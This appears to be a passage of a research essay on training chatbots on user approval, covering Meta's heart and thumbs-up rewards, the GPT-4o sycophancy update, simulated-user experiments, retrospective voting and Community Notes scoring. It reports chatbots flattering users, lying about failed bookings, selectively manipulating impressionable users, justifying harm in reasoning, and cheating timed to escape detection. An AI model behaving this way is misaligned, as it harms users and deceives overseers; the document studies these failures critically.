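
Others think later consent isn't needed. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that stopping an impaired person from crossing the unsafe bridge is justified even if they condemn it afterwards, as long as nobody knew they would. Their protest makes it wrong to stop them again. A learner could likewise treat disapproval as a reason to change what it does next.

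### Where the positions part

The deepest disagreement is about whether anyone can judge between a person's earlier and later selves from outside them all. According to ideal observer theories, a fully informed, impartial judge could. Pettigrew constructs a shared standpoint from the selves, but this requires choosing how much weight to give each one. Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that people can be rational about decisions that change who they are, because such a decision also changes the standard for judging it. If she was right, a developer can't work out which of Alice's selves to serve by collecting better data about her.

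The dispute about how people acquire their values would remain even if everyone agreed on that. Under real-time reward, Bob's satisfaction counts however it came about, whereas Carter and Elster hold that the history of a preference can disqualify it. Their view fits most people's intuitions about Bob and Diana, but a developer who adopted it would need to find out why a rater's values changed. Ratings don't record this, and a chatbot may use much the same techniques to talk someone out of a prejudice as to talk them into it.

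Reflection helps with part of the problem. If Alice approves only because she thinks fast food is harmless, telling her the facts may change her answer, and Carter's theory allows for that. If she knows the risks and has stopped caring about them, she will reflect with the values the assistant gave her and approve again. Laurie Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off after it. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could pass this test, and suggested that people should agree both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends his condition to whole policies, so it rules out Alice's treatment, and it would also rule out nudging Diana.

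The economist David George looked for a more stable standard in second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want. If these stay the same while ordinary preferences change, they can be used to judge the change. Diana may wish to be someone who exercises even when she is too tired to want a nudge, in which case the trainer's nudge fits her second-order preference. Alice's case is less clear. If she still wishes she cared about her health, the assistant has failed her by a standard she accepts. If its reassurance has removed that wish too, only her original request counts against the five-star rating.

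## What do systems learn when they are trained on users' approval?

Alice's assistant is a thought experiment, but Meta and OpenAI have both trained real chatbots on their users' approval and described what happened. Approval here means a rating, such as a heart or a thumbs-up, that a user gives during the conversation.

The main argument for training on users' approval is that it comes from the people who use the product. In ordinary RLHF, the judges are often paid raters who follow the developer's guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that such raters may not share users' priorities. For example, a rater can check that a reply about a break-up follows the guidelines, but only the user knows whether it helped. Users' reactions also cost the developer almost nothing and keep arriving after release.

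### Training on hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do this for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues chose this signal because it had the strongest link with whether new users were still active in their second week. When the share of a user's first-day replies that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. If half of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 52%. The link may not be causal, since enthusiastic people might both give more hearts and be more likely to come back.

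The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They chose the replies so that 10% had hearts. Every reply without a heart counted as a failure, so if a user read a correct answer and closed the app without giving it a heart, it got the same label as a wrong answer.

For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts. But nobody had trained those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation couldn't show whether the forecasts would stay accurate once a version was trained to earn them.

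Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger model that differed only in the weight they gave to hearts. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a safety reward, both based on experts' comparisons. The program repeatedly generated four replies and trained the model on the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty to keep it close to where it started. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

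| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Acceptable requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to about 1,100 and 1,280. The reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33%, so its forecasts were still roughly right after training. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, by contrast, policies found outputs that a reward model overrated. The problem here was mainly what hearts measure.

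The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so it rewarded accuracy only weakly.

Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts rose. Han and colleagues report drops of 4% and 16%, but these percentages depend on the scale's arbitrary zero point. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that experts would prefer the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, which describes these results too favorably.

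Training on hearts also discouraged refusals. People seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, so the reward model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

### "Bye! Sending Love!"

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. A satisfied user who was about to leave could account for both, so the goodbye probably didn't cause the heart. But the reward model learned only that the two went together, so the policy trained with it learned to say goodbye.

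The version with the highest weight on hearts ended conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" when users didn't want to leave. One user typed gibberish several times and got another farewell each time. The version with the lower weight didn't repeat farewells, but it once answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a goodbye would be rewarded only where it made sense.

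Another team at Meta ran into similar problems with thumbs-up reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. They also tended to react to the final answer rather than to the clarifying questions before it. When a chatbot helps a customer in a shop, its most valuable message might be "Do you need 8K?", but the thumbs-up would go to the recommendation that follows. A model of thumbs-up reactions therefore favours long answers over questions.

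The conversation around a reply caused two other faults in the reward model. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A reward model could therefore predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply. It also put too much weight on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier messages. Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

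Their goal was still engagement, measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much. Seven of the eight versions released after launch did better on both measures than the version they replaced. The exception was version 12. A reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on real users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on conversations collected internally. In the live test, people used the characters about as regularly as before, but 2.9% less overall. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The team blamed excessive optimisation against the reward model, rather than user reactions in particular, and afterwards tried to keep the share of such comparisons won by a new version below 65%.

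A live test like this can catch a policy that scores highly on the reward model but doesn't please users. It would miss a policy that gets people to use a product more than is good for them, because the extra use would count as a success.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had trouble with approval on a larger scale, when 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. An update to its GPT-4o model made the chatbot noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong and, late that night, changed the chatbot's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

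OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On May 2 it gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

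OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable replies. Memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

An example with invented numbers shows how an added reward can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while thumbs ratings score the flattering reply 0.6 higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs ratings 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering reply wins by 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.04, even though the primary signal still favours the honest reply by 0.2.

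OpenAI's accounts make it unclear how new its use of thumbs ratings was. OpenAI first described the ratings as part of how it already taught its models, but later described them as an additional reward. Willison (2025), who writes about AI on a personal blog, was surprised that OpenAI appeared not to have used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI had previously used the ratings for something else, such as choosing training examples.

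Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the chatbot. But the new reward also came from thumbs ratings, so if people rate flattery too highly, the reward and the test share that error. The automated tests also gave generally good results, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

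Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose positive numbers from users over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI said it would treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers and, in some cases, let volunteers try models early. In August 2025, it said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. Such measures should help with advice that people come to regret, but not with flattery they remain happy about. Many Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs-up after acting on them.

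The episode is strong evidence that users' approval can hide sycophancy from a developer. It is weaker evidence that rewarding approval caused the sycophancy, because several things changed at once and neither account reports a test that removed only the reward based on thumbs ratings.

### When a few users are easy to influence

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already tested approval as the main reward in a controlled experiment, although with simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with a small Llama 3 model that had been through safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate the conversations. They trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and trained it again.

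The simulated users talked about personal problems, bookings, risky choices or politics. The researchers had set them up to approve of certain bad replies, and within a few rounds the chatbot learned to give those replies. It supported harmful habits, endorsed extreme opinions and told users that failed bookings had gone through. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, also learned harmful behaviour.

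In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only some of the users easy to influence. They gave each user a short description that hinted at their character. Even when just 2% were easy to influence, the chatbot learned to treat them badly and everybody else well.

Training rewards this because it raises the average approval rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that independent users approve of honest replies 80% of the time and flattering ones 20% of the time, while the impressionable 2% of users approve of honest replies 20% of the time and flattering ones 90% of the time.

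| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 78.8% |
| Flattering with everyone | 21.4% |
| Flattering only with the 2% | 80.2% |

A model gets the most approval by flattering only the people who reward flattery. This raises average approval by just 1.4 points, and a developer who reads a random sample of conversations will find that 98% are fine. Paid raters are less exposed to this targeting, as Williams and colleagues point out, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, whereas a user may have told it a great deal.

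One of the two kinds of safeguard the researchers tried was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. The harmful training alone often left those scores unchanged, as it did when only 2% of users were easy to influence.

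The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the bad behaviour, but no version worked well in every setting. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of booking, which the filter seldom flagged as harmful.

When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. Nobody had trained it on such reasoning. A developer checking the reasoning for signs of bad intent might find it reassuring.

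The simulation shows what training does if some users reward bad replies, but not how many real users would reward them. Williams and colleagues admit that one of their settings was unrealistic because its simulated users had a good experience after making a harmful choice and then rated the chatbot more highly. They also used conversations of only one or two exchanges. Their training method was too unstable in longer conversations to produce more harm, so they couldn't test whether a chatbot would learn to change somebody gradually.

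### Traits that come along with good answers

Judges can reward an unwanted trait without liking it when a model's better answers also happen to contain that trait, as Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a model to mention "AI" in its good answers to some prompts but not in its poor ones. A language model then compared the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the pairs, only the winning answer contained the word, while in about 0.1% only the losing answer did. Human judges showed the same pattern.

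When two answers were otherwise similar, the language model judging them chose the one without the word 79% of the time. But the comparisons recorded only which answer won, not why, and the reward model trained on them usually scored the answer with the word higher. After reinforcement learning, the share of replies containing the word rose from 19% to almost 100%.

The researchers call this *alignment tampering*, because the model influences the data that people use to correct it. Despite the name, the effect does not require intent. It also occurred with brand promotion, political propaganda and a tendency towards self-preservation. In those tests, the researchers only picked the highest-scoring of up to 16 replies, without further training.

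The trait must be linked to quality for selection to make it more common. Picking the best of 16 replies raised the word's frequency from 11% to 33% when the link was weak, but didn't raise it when the link was negligible. Using a neutral reward model from elsewhere didn't solve the problem, because the best answers available still contained the word.

Remedies that limited use of the word also limited gains in quality. With two specialised reward models, the word appeared in at most 59% and 67% of replies, but the resulting policies beat the original model only 64% and 70% of the time. A third reward model led to a success rate above 90%, but the word appeared in essentially every reply. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons suppressed the word by the fifth round but also slowed the improvement in quality.

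Hahm and colleagues built the link on purpose and left open whether ordinary training produces one. In the related case of Meta's goodbyes, nobody designed the link, but it came from when users give hearts, not from any connection between goodbyes and good answers.

### What agreeable chatbots do to their users

If training on approval makes chatbots more agreeable, that agreeableness may in turn affect the people whose approval trains them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a three-week study of 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

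After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better, found it more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice than people who used the neutral one. A developer who compared the two by immediate ratings would choose the sycophantic one.

The other measures don't support that choice. People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. A random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group also had a weaker preference for asking friends and family for advice over asking the chatbot, by 0.37 points or 0.19 standard deviations.

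These effects are small, and the satisfaction measure was exploratory. The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on the time people spent with others, their intellectual humility or their emotional well-being, so the study found no lasting benefit to match the better ratings. The researchers also chose topics on which agreement could be harmful, so the differences might be smaller in everyday use.

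In a separate study, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the others to say that their chatbot gave the most useful advice.

Talking to a friendly chatbot can shift people's preferences towards AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then talked for five minutes to one or the other, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift also occurred among people who had originally wanted a human.

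Shi and colleagues then worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned the kind of topic at random and asked people, before and after the study, whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose AI: before → after | Would choose a human: before → after |
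|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Overall, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%, each a change of about 0.12 standard deviations. Preferences barely changed in the non-personal group, so the content of the conversations seems to matter more than familiarity with the chatbot. People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose AI afterwards, but this is only a correlation. The study also did not measure whom people actually turned to, only what they said they would choose.

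Some of this shift may be reasonable learning. After five minutes with the AI, people rated the emotional support it could give 0.91 standard deviations higher than they had expected they would. Someone who wrongly thought a chatbot would be cold has learned something true. The lower satisfaction with real friends in the three-week study is harder to explain this way. It seems to come from comparing friends with the chatbot, because it was related to how close the chatbot came to making people feel as understood as other humans did.

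No study has followed the whole loop, in which approval makes a chatbot more agreeable, the chatbot changes its users, and their new ratings train the next version. Ibrahim and colleagues used written instructions to make chatbots sycophantic, and Shi and colleagues didn't train their chatbots on the participants' ratings. The theory of changing rewards predicts that such a loop could reward influence over users, but these experiments show only that agreeable or supportive conversations can move people's preferences in a direction that would favour the chatbot.

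### How developers use approval now

Meta's published practice has become more cautious. As of March 2026, Nie and colleagues were using trained annotators' preferences as the main reward. They predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, but used these predictions only to help rank candidate replies, the best of which became training examples.

Ranking is fairly similar to a direct reward. Han and colleagues' program also generated several replies and trained on the highest-scoring one, which was enough to produce the goodbyes. Ranking alone also amplified the unwanted traits in Hahm and colleagues' experiments. The protection comes from giving users' reactions less weight and limiting how much each version can change.

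OpenAI still collects thumbs ratings for training. Even when people have opted out of training, the company may use an entire conversation if they choose to rate a reply in it, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The rating itself is not necessarily used as a reward. Developers can also use a thumbs-down to find a fault, and according to OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

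Approval may be more useful as a measurement than as a target. Meta's model of hearts predicted users' reactions well, and Han and colleagues recommend using it to check new versions, alongside separate tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The separate tests are essential, because OpenAI also used approval as a check, and users approved of the sycophantic update. The useful warnings came from disagreement between judges. At Meta, the two sets of conversations led to opposite conclusions about version 12, and at OpenAI, a few testers disliked a model that users had approved of.

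## How well does a whole public judge results?

A user who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up is judging a single reply, while millions of voters in an election judge years of results at once. Political scientists call it *retrospective voting* when people vote for or against those in office based on how things have gone. They have studied it for decades, which makes elections the best-documented case of a public rewarding outcomes.

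### Relief and preparedness

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in almost every American county with that county's results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings.

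The president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person. Spending on preparedness brought the party no detectable gain, although each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The statistical margin around the $7 runs from roughly $1.60 to $13, but even the low end is more than the dollar spent. Over the same years, preparedness spending fell from 28 cents to 5 cents for each dollar of relief.

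Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations. Relief in the last year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so voters weren't simply forgetting the earlier part of the term. Preparedness projects that began and ended under one president also won no votes, so confusion about who deserved the credit is an unlikely cause. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, and hardly any preparedness money went to individuals. Another possible reason, which they didn't test, is that nobody can see how bad a flood would have been without the flood defences.

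The damage itself did not detectably reduce the vote share of the president's party. An official who cared only about votes would therefore have good reason to send money after a disaster but little reason to prevent one.

### Recent results and irrelevant luck

Election results have many causes, so Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, used simple games instead. Participants received payments from an "allocator", which stood in for an official, and then chose whether to keep it or take a new one. The researchers told them to weigh all the payments equally and gave them a financial reason to do so. Even so, participants who learned of the choice only shortly beforehand gave too much weight to recent payments. An unrelated lottery and rhetoric that drew attention to recent results also affected people's choices.

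People may judge results better when they can form their view as the results come in. In eleven experiments that allowed this, Hart and Matthews (2023) found little support for "blind retrospection", in which people punish officials for whatever goes wrong, but they did find a clear bias towards recent results.

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence for blind retrospection comes from shark attacks. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in a 2016 book that fatal attacks off New Jersey in the summer of 1916 reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share by about 3 percentage points in four beach counties that November. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2016) collected all 97 recorded fatal attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. On average, the president's party lost 0.5 points in the affected county, aKchange that was not statistically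 distinguishable from zero. They also compared coastal with inland counties in nearly 600 cases without an attack. The difference was at least as large as New Jersey's in 32% of these cases, and it was statistically significant in 27%, when only 5% should be significant by chance.

Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks generally affect elections. In 1916 the resorts were 75% vacant in high season and people explicitly blamed Wilson, neither of which is true of a typical attack. They added that the comparisons without sharks show only that many things influence elections. That is true, but if coastal counties so often swing differently from inland ones, a single 3-point swing is weak evidence that the attacks had an effect. The shark data have no bearing on Achen and Bartels's other evidence, which comes from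 a century of droughts and floods. Fowler and Hall also mention that sensible voters might learn from a disaster how well an official prepares and responds.

The dispute over sport has been similar. Healy, Malhotra and Cecilia Mo reported in 2010 that local college football results affected elections. Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes then found that the apparent effect was larger in counties that cared less about college football. They found no effect from the more popular professional league, and concluded on the website Good Authority that the original result was probably a false positive. Mo, Malhotra and others later added new games to the analysis. According to Fowler's account in *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes* (2022), the results became weaker, but most were still in the expected direction. So irrelevant luck can affect people's choices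 in a game, but the evidence that it decides many votes is weak.

### Pandering

Officials also adapt to being judged. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts (2001) and Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (2004) built models of *pandering*, in which an official chooses a policy because the public thinks it is best, despite knowing that another would be better.

In a simplified version, voters think policy A is probably better than policy B, but the official has private information and is 80% sure that B is better. If voters learn the result by election day, they keep an official who chose correctly. If they don't learn it by then, they keep one who chose A. This is reasonable, because a competent official is more likely to choose the better policy, which they think is probably A.

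Let q be the chance that the result is known in time, and p the official's confidence in B. Choosing B leads to re-election with probability qp. Choosing A leads to it with probability (1 − q) + q(1 − p). B is the better choice for an official who wants only to stay in office if

q > 1 / (2p)

With p = 0.8, the official will choose B only if the result has at least a 62.5% chance of being known before the vote. Even an official who is certain about B will choose A if that chance is below 50%. Real officials may also care about the policy, and one who is sure to win has no need to pander.

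A trained policy resembles the official who cares only about re-election, because training adjusts it towards whatever gets reward. If most customers rate a shop's chatbot before their television arrives, q is low, and the chatbot gets more reward by agreeing with what they already believe about televisions.

### Which of these errors would a trained system inherit?

The public's neglect of preparedness would probably carry over to AI training based on users' judgements. Users thank an assistant that recovers lost files, but not one that quietly backs them up while the disk works. If gratitude is the reward, training favours recovery over backups. Pandering also carries over wherever people judge before the results are in, and so does the weight people give to recent events. A chatbot can also use rhetoric to influence its ratings, by reminding users of its latest success before they rate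 it.

Irrelevant luck should do less harm in training than in an election. A football result has nothing to do with what a chatbot did, so its effect on ratings averages out over many days. But on any one day, it can put many people in the same mood. Suppose individual ratings vary by one star and a shared mood typically moves them all by 0.05 stars. With 10,000 ratings in a day, individual variation adds an error of only 0.01 stars to the average, but the shared error is still 0.05. Collecting ratings over more days reduces the shared error, but adding more raters doesn't. A developer can also test two versions of a chatbot on the same day so that the mood affects both equally, whereas voters can't compare two presidents in office at the same time.

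Other weaknesses are specific to elections. A voter has one vote to judge thousands of decisions, and may cast it out of party loyalty. A developer can ask about one decision at a time, and can measure prevented damage separately rather than relying on people to notice it.

### How Community Notes combines ratings

A plain vote count can reward something that one large group loves and everybody else dislikes. The Democratic AI experiment had this weakness because it trained its rule to win as many votes as possible. Community Notes, which the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts, instead shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Volunteers propose the notes and rate one another's as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).

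Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at the core of the system. It predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

1. The general level μ is the same for every rating, and reflects how generous raters are overall.
2. The rater term iᵤ is higher for people who call most notes helpful.
3. The viewpoint factors fᵤ and fₙ describe the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions.
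4. The note term iₙ is what remains, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

A program adjusts all these numbers until the predictions are close to the actual ratings. It receives no information about anyone's politics. If the same people keep agreeing with one another, giving them similar viewpoint factors makes the predictions more accurate. In practice, the factor closely follows the left-right divide.

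Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint factor of −1 and 20 have +1, every rater term is zero, and μ is 0.2. They rate two notes either helpful or not helpful:

| | Helpful, according to the 80 | Helpful, according to the 20 | Helpful, according to all | Note's viewpoint factor | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

The prediction for note A is 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1) × (−0.4) = 0.9 for the larger group and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the smaller group. Note A ranks ahead of B by a plain count but behind it by the note term, and if the threshold for showing a note is 0.4, only B appears.

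*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that the real program also penalises large values, which lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. The penalty is fixed, so its effect shrinks as ratings accumulate. If the other terms stay the same, n ratings that point to a note term of m give a score of about nm / (n + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With m = 0.5 and λ = 5, a note scores 0.25 after five ratings and 0.4 after 20.

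### Training a writer on the note term

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose *reinforcement learning from community feedback*, which uses the note term as a reward for language models that write notes. A reward model would predict how various types of user would rate a draft, and a program would calculate the expected note term from those predictions. The language model would then train to increase that term. In the example above, it would learn to write notes like B, rather than notes like A, which a majority-based reward would teach it to write. People would still rate every published note.

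*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, X's own AI system for writing notes. One of its models had extra training on what people previously found helpful, though the paper doesn't say that the note term was the reward. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using only 22% of the ratings.

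Li and Bakker ran an independent AI note writer for three months from November 2025 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Of the AI notes, 13% reached helpful status, compared with 18% of the human notes. But the AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. Individual raters scored the AI notes higher on a scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. When the researchers recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

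Human suggestions can improve such notes. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which a language model drafts and then revises after people rate them and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions up to early May. The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, and suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were among those linked to the largest gains. Some of the improvement may be luck, because X is more likely to replace poorly rated versions, and a draft with unlucky early ratings would tend to score higher next time anyway.

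Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. De and colleagues point to a lack of ratings. Each revision counts as a new note and has to collect ratings again, but only 41% of those who rated a first version came back for the second. The median collaborative note had five raters, even counting all its versions. Most collaborative notes were also on posts that had no other note, and those posts may have been harder cases.

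### Withdrawing notes that are doing badly

The Community Writer also deletes notes that seem likely to fail. Once a note has three ratings, a program checks it every minute, using how many raters with different viewpoints gave each kind of rating and the reasons they gave. The program can delete a note with three or four ratings if its confidence is very high, and it uses a less strict test once the note has five.

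This saves effort, because a note needs about ten ratings to reach helpful status. Of the ratings given to the Community Writer's notes, 29% went to notes that became helpful, compared with 17% for the most successful human writers. Deletion also lowers the share of notes officially rated "not helpful", since many are deleted before they get that rating. That drop doesn't mean the writing has improved, so Miller and colleagues count deleted notes as low-quality outcomes too. X also counts deleted notes against the number a writer may submit.

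Deletion can also affect later notes. Before a draft is published, another part of the system compares it with recent successes and failures, and the failures include deleted notes. If three hasty raters get a good note deleted, the system then treats that note as an example of what to avoid.

### What agreement leaves out

Agreement between opposing groups is an imperfect test of truth. A mistake that both sides share can get a high note term, and a correct note gets a low one if one side refuses to accept it. The formula removes only disagreement that follows the viewpoint factor. If people on the left and right both overlook preparedness, a reward based on their agreement would leave it out too.

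The record so far is good on at least one topic. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But the study was done before X let AI write notes, and accuracy could fall once an AI writer is trained to earn high ratings. Li and colleagues warn that a model could learn to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong, and to find seemingly solid evidence for almost any claim.

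The people who rate are also few and unusual. Those who rated collaborative notes had more polarised viewpoints than other raters and had cast several times as many ratings. The formula can balance raters' political views, but it can't account for the opinions of people who never rate.

Most ratings also come early. Speed matters because misleading posts spread quickly, and the Community Writer's largest source of posts includes some only minutes old. A collaborative note's status locks after two weeks without changes, although the facts of a war or a medical scare may take months to establish. In that respect, these are immediate ratings, however many people give them. A developer could ask the same raters again once the facts were clear, but the formula doesn't require it.

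A writer can also earn agreement by avoiding anything contentious. Li and colleagues expect that a model trained only on the note term would settle into a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and they suggest an extra reward for novelty. Novelty in style wouldn't stop a writer from choosing easy subjects. The Community Writer already uses a model to pick posts where a note is likely to succeed. In its largest source of posts, this filter drops about a quarter of the posts where human writers produced a helpful note. People still cover some of the posts the AI misses, and 30% of posts with a helpful note in June 2026 had no AI note.

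## Is it safer to approve actions in advance than to reward results?

Some AI safety researchers think developers should reward very capable systems only for steps that an overseer approves before seeing the results. Even when early ratings mislead, they oppose waiting to judge until people know more, because a system trained on results will learn whatever leads to a good verdict, including methods that nobody understands. Ajeya Cotra's *Techniques for enhancing human feedback* gives the example of a model trained to maximise quarterly profits, which might steal money, manipulate whoever keeps the accounts, or gain enough power to tamper with the measurements.

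### Would waiting longer catch the cheating?

A judge who misses a trick after four days may discover it after 60, so one remedy is to correct rewards later. Cotra considers this in Cold Takes' *Appendices* (2022), which imagines an AI system called Alex that learns from human feedback on many kinds of tasks. If the developers discover that Alex lied to get a reward, they can replace the reward with a large penalty. Cotra expects Alex to learn to avoid only the lies that somebody could expose before the rewards become final.

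Suppose 95 of every 100 versions of a chatbot cheat whenever they will go undetected for at least a week, and the other five cheat only when nobody will ever find out. Penalties after 60 days remove many of the 95 but none of the five. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes this as a ratchet, because each round of punishment favours more patient or harder-to-detect cheating.

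Better-informed judges don't fully solve this, since one of them has to make the final judgement, and a system can learn to satisfy that judge. Cotra compares this to the medieval Catholic Church training an AI. Even if the Church's best scholars gave the rewards, the AI wouldn't earn the most reward by being completely honest.

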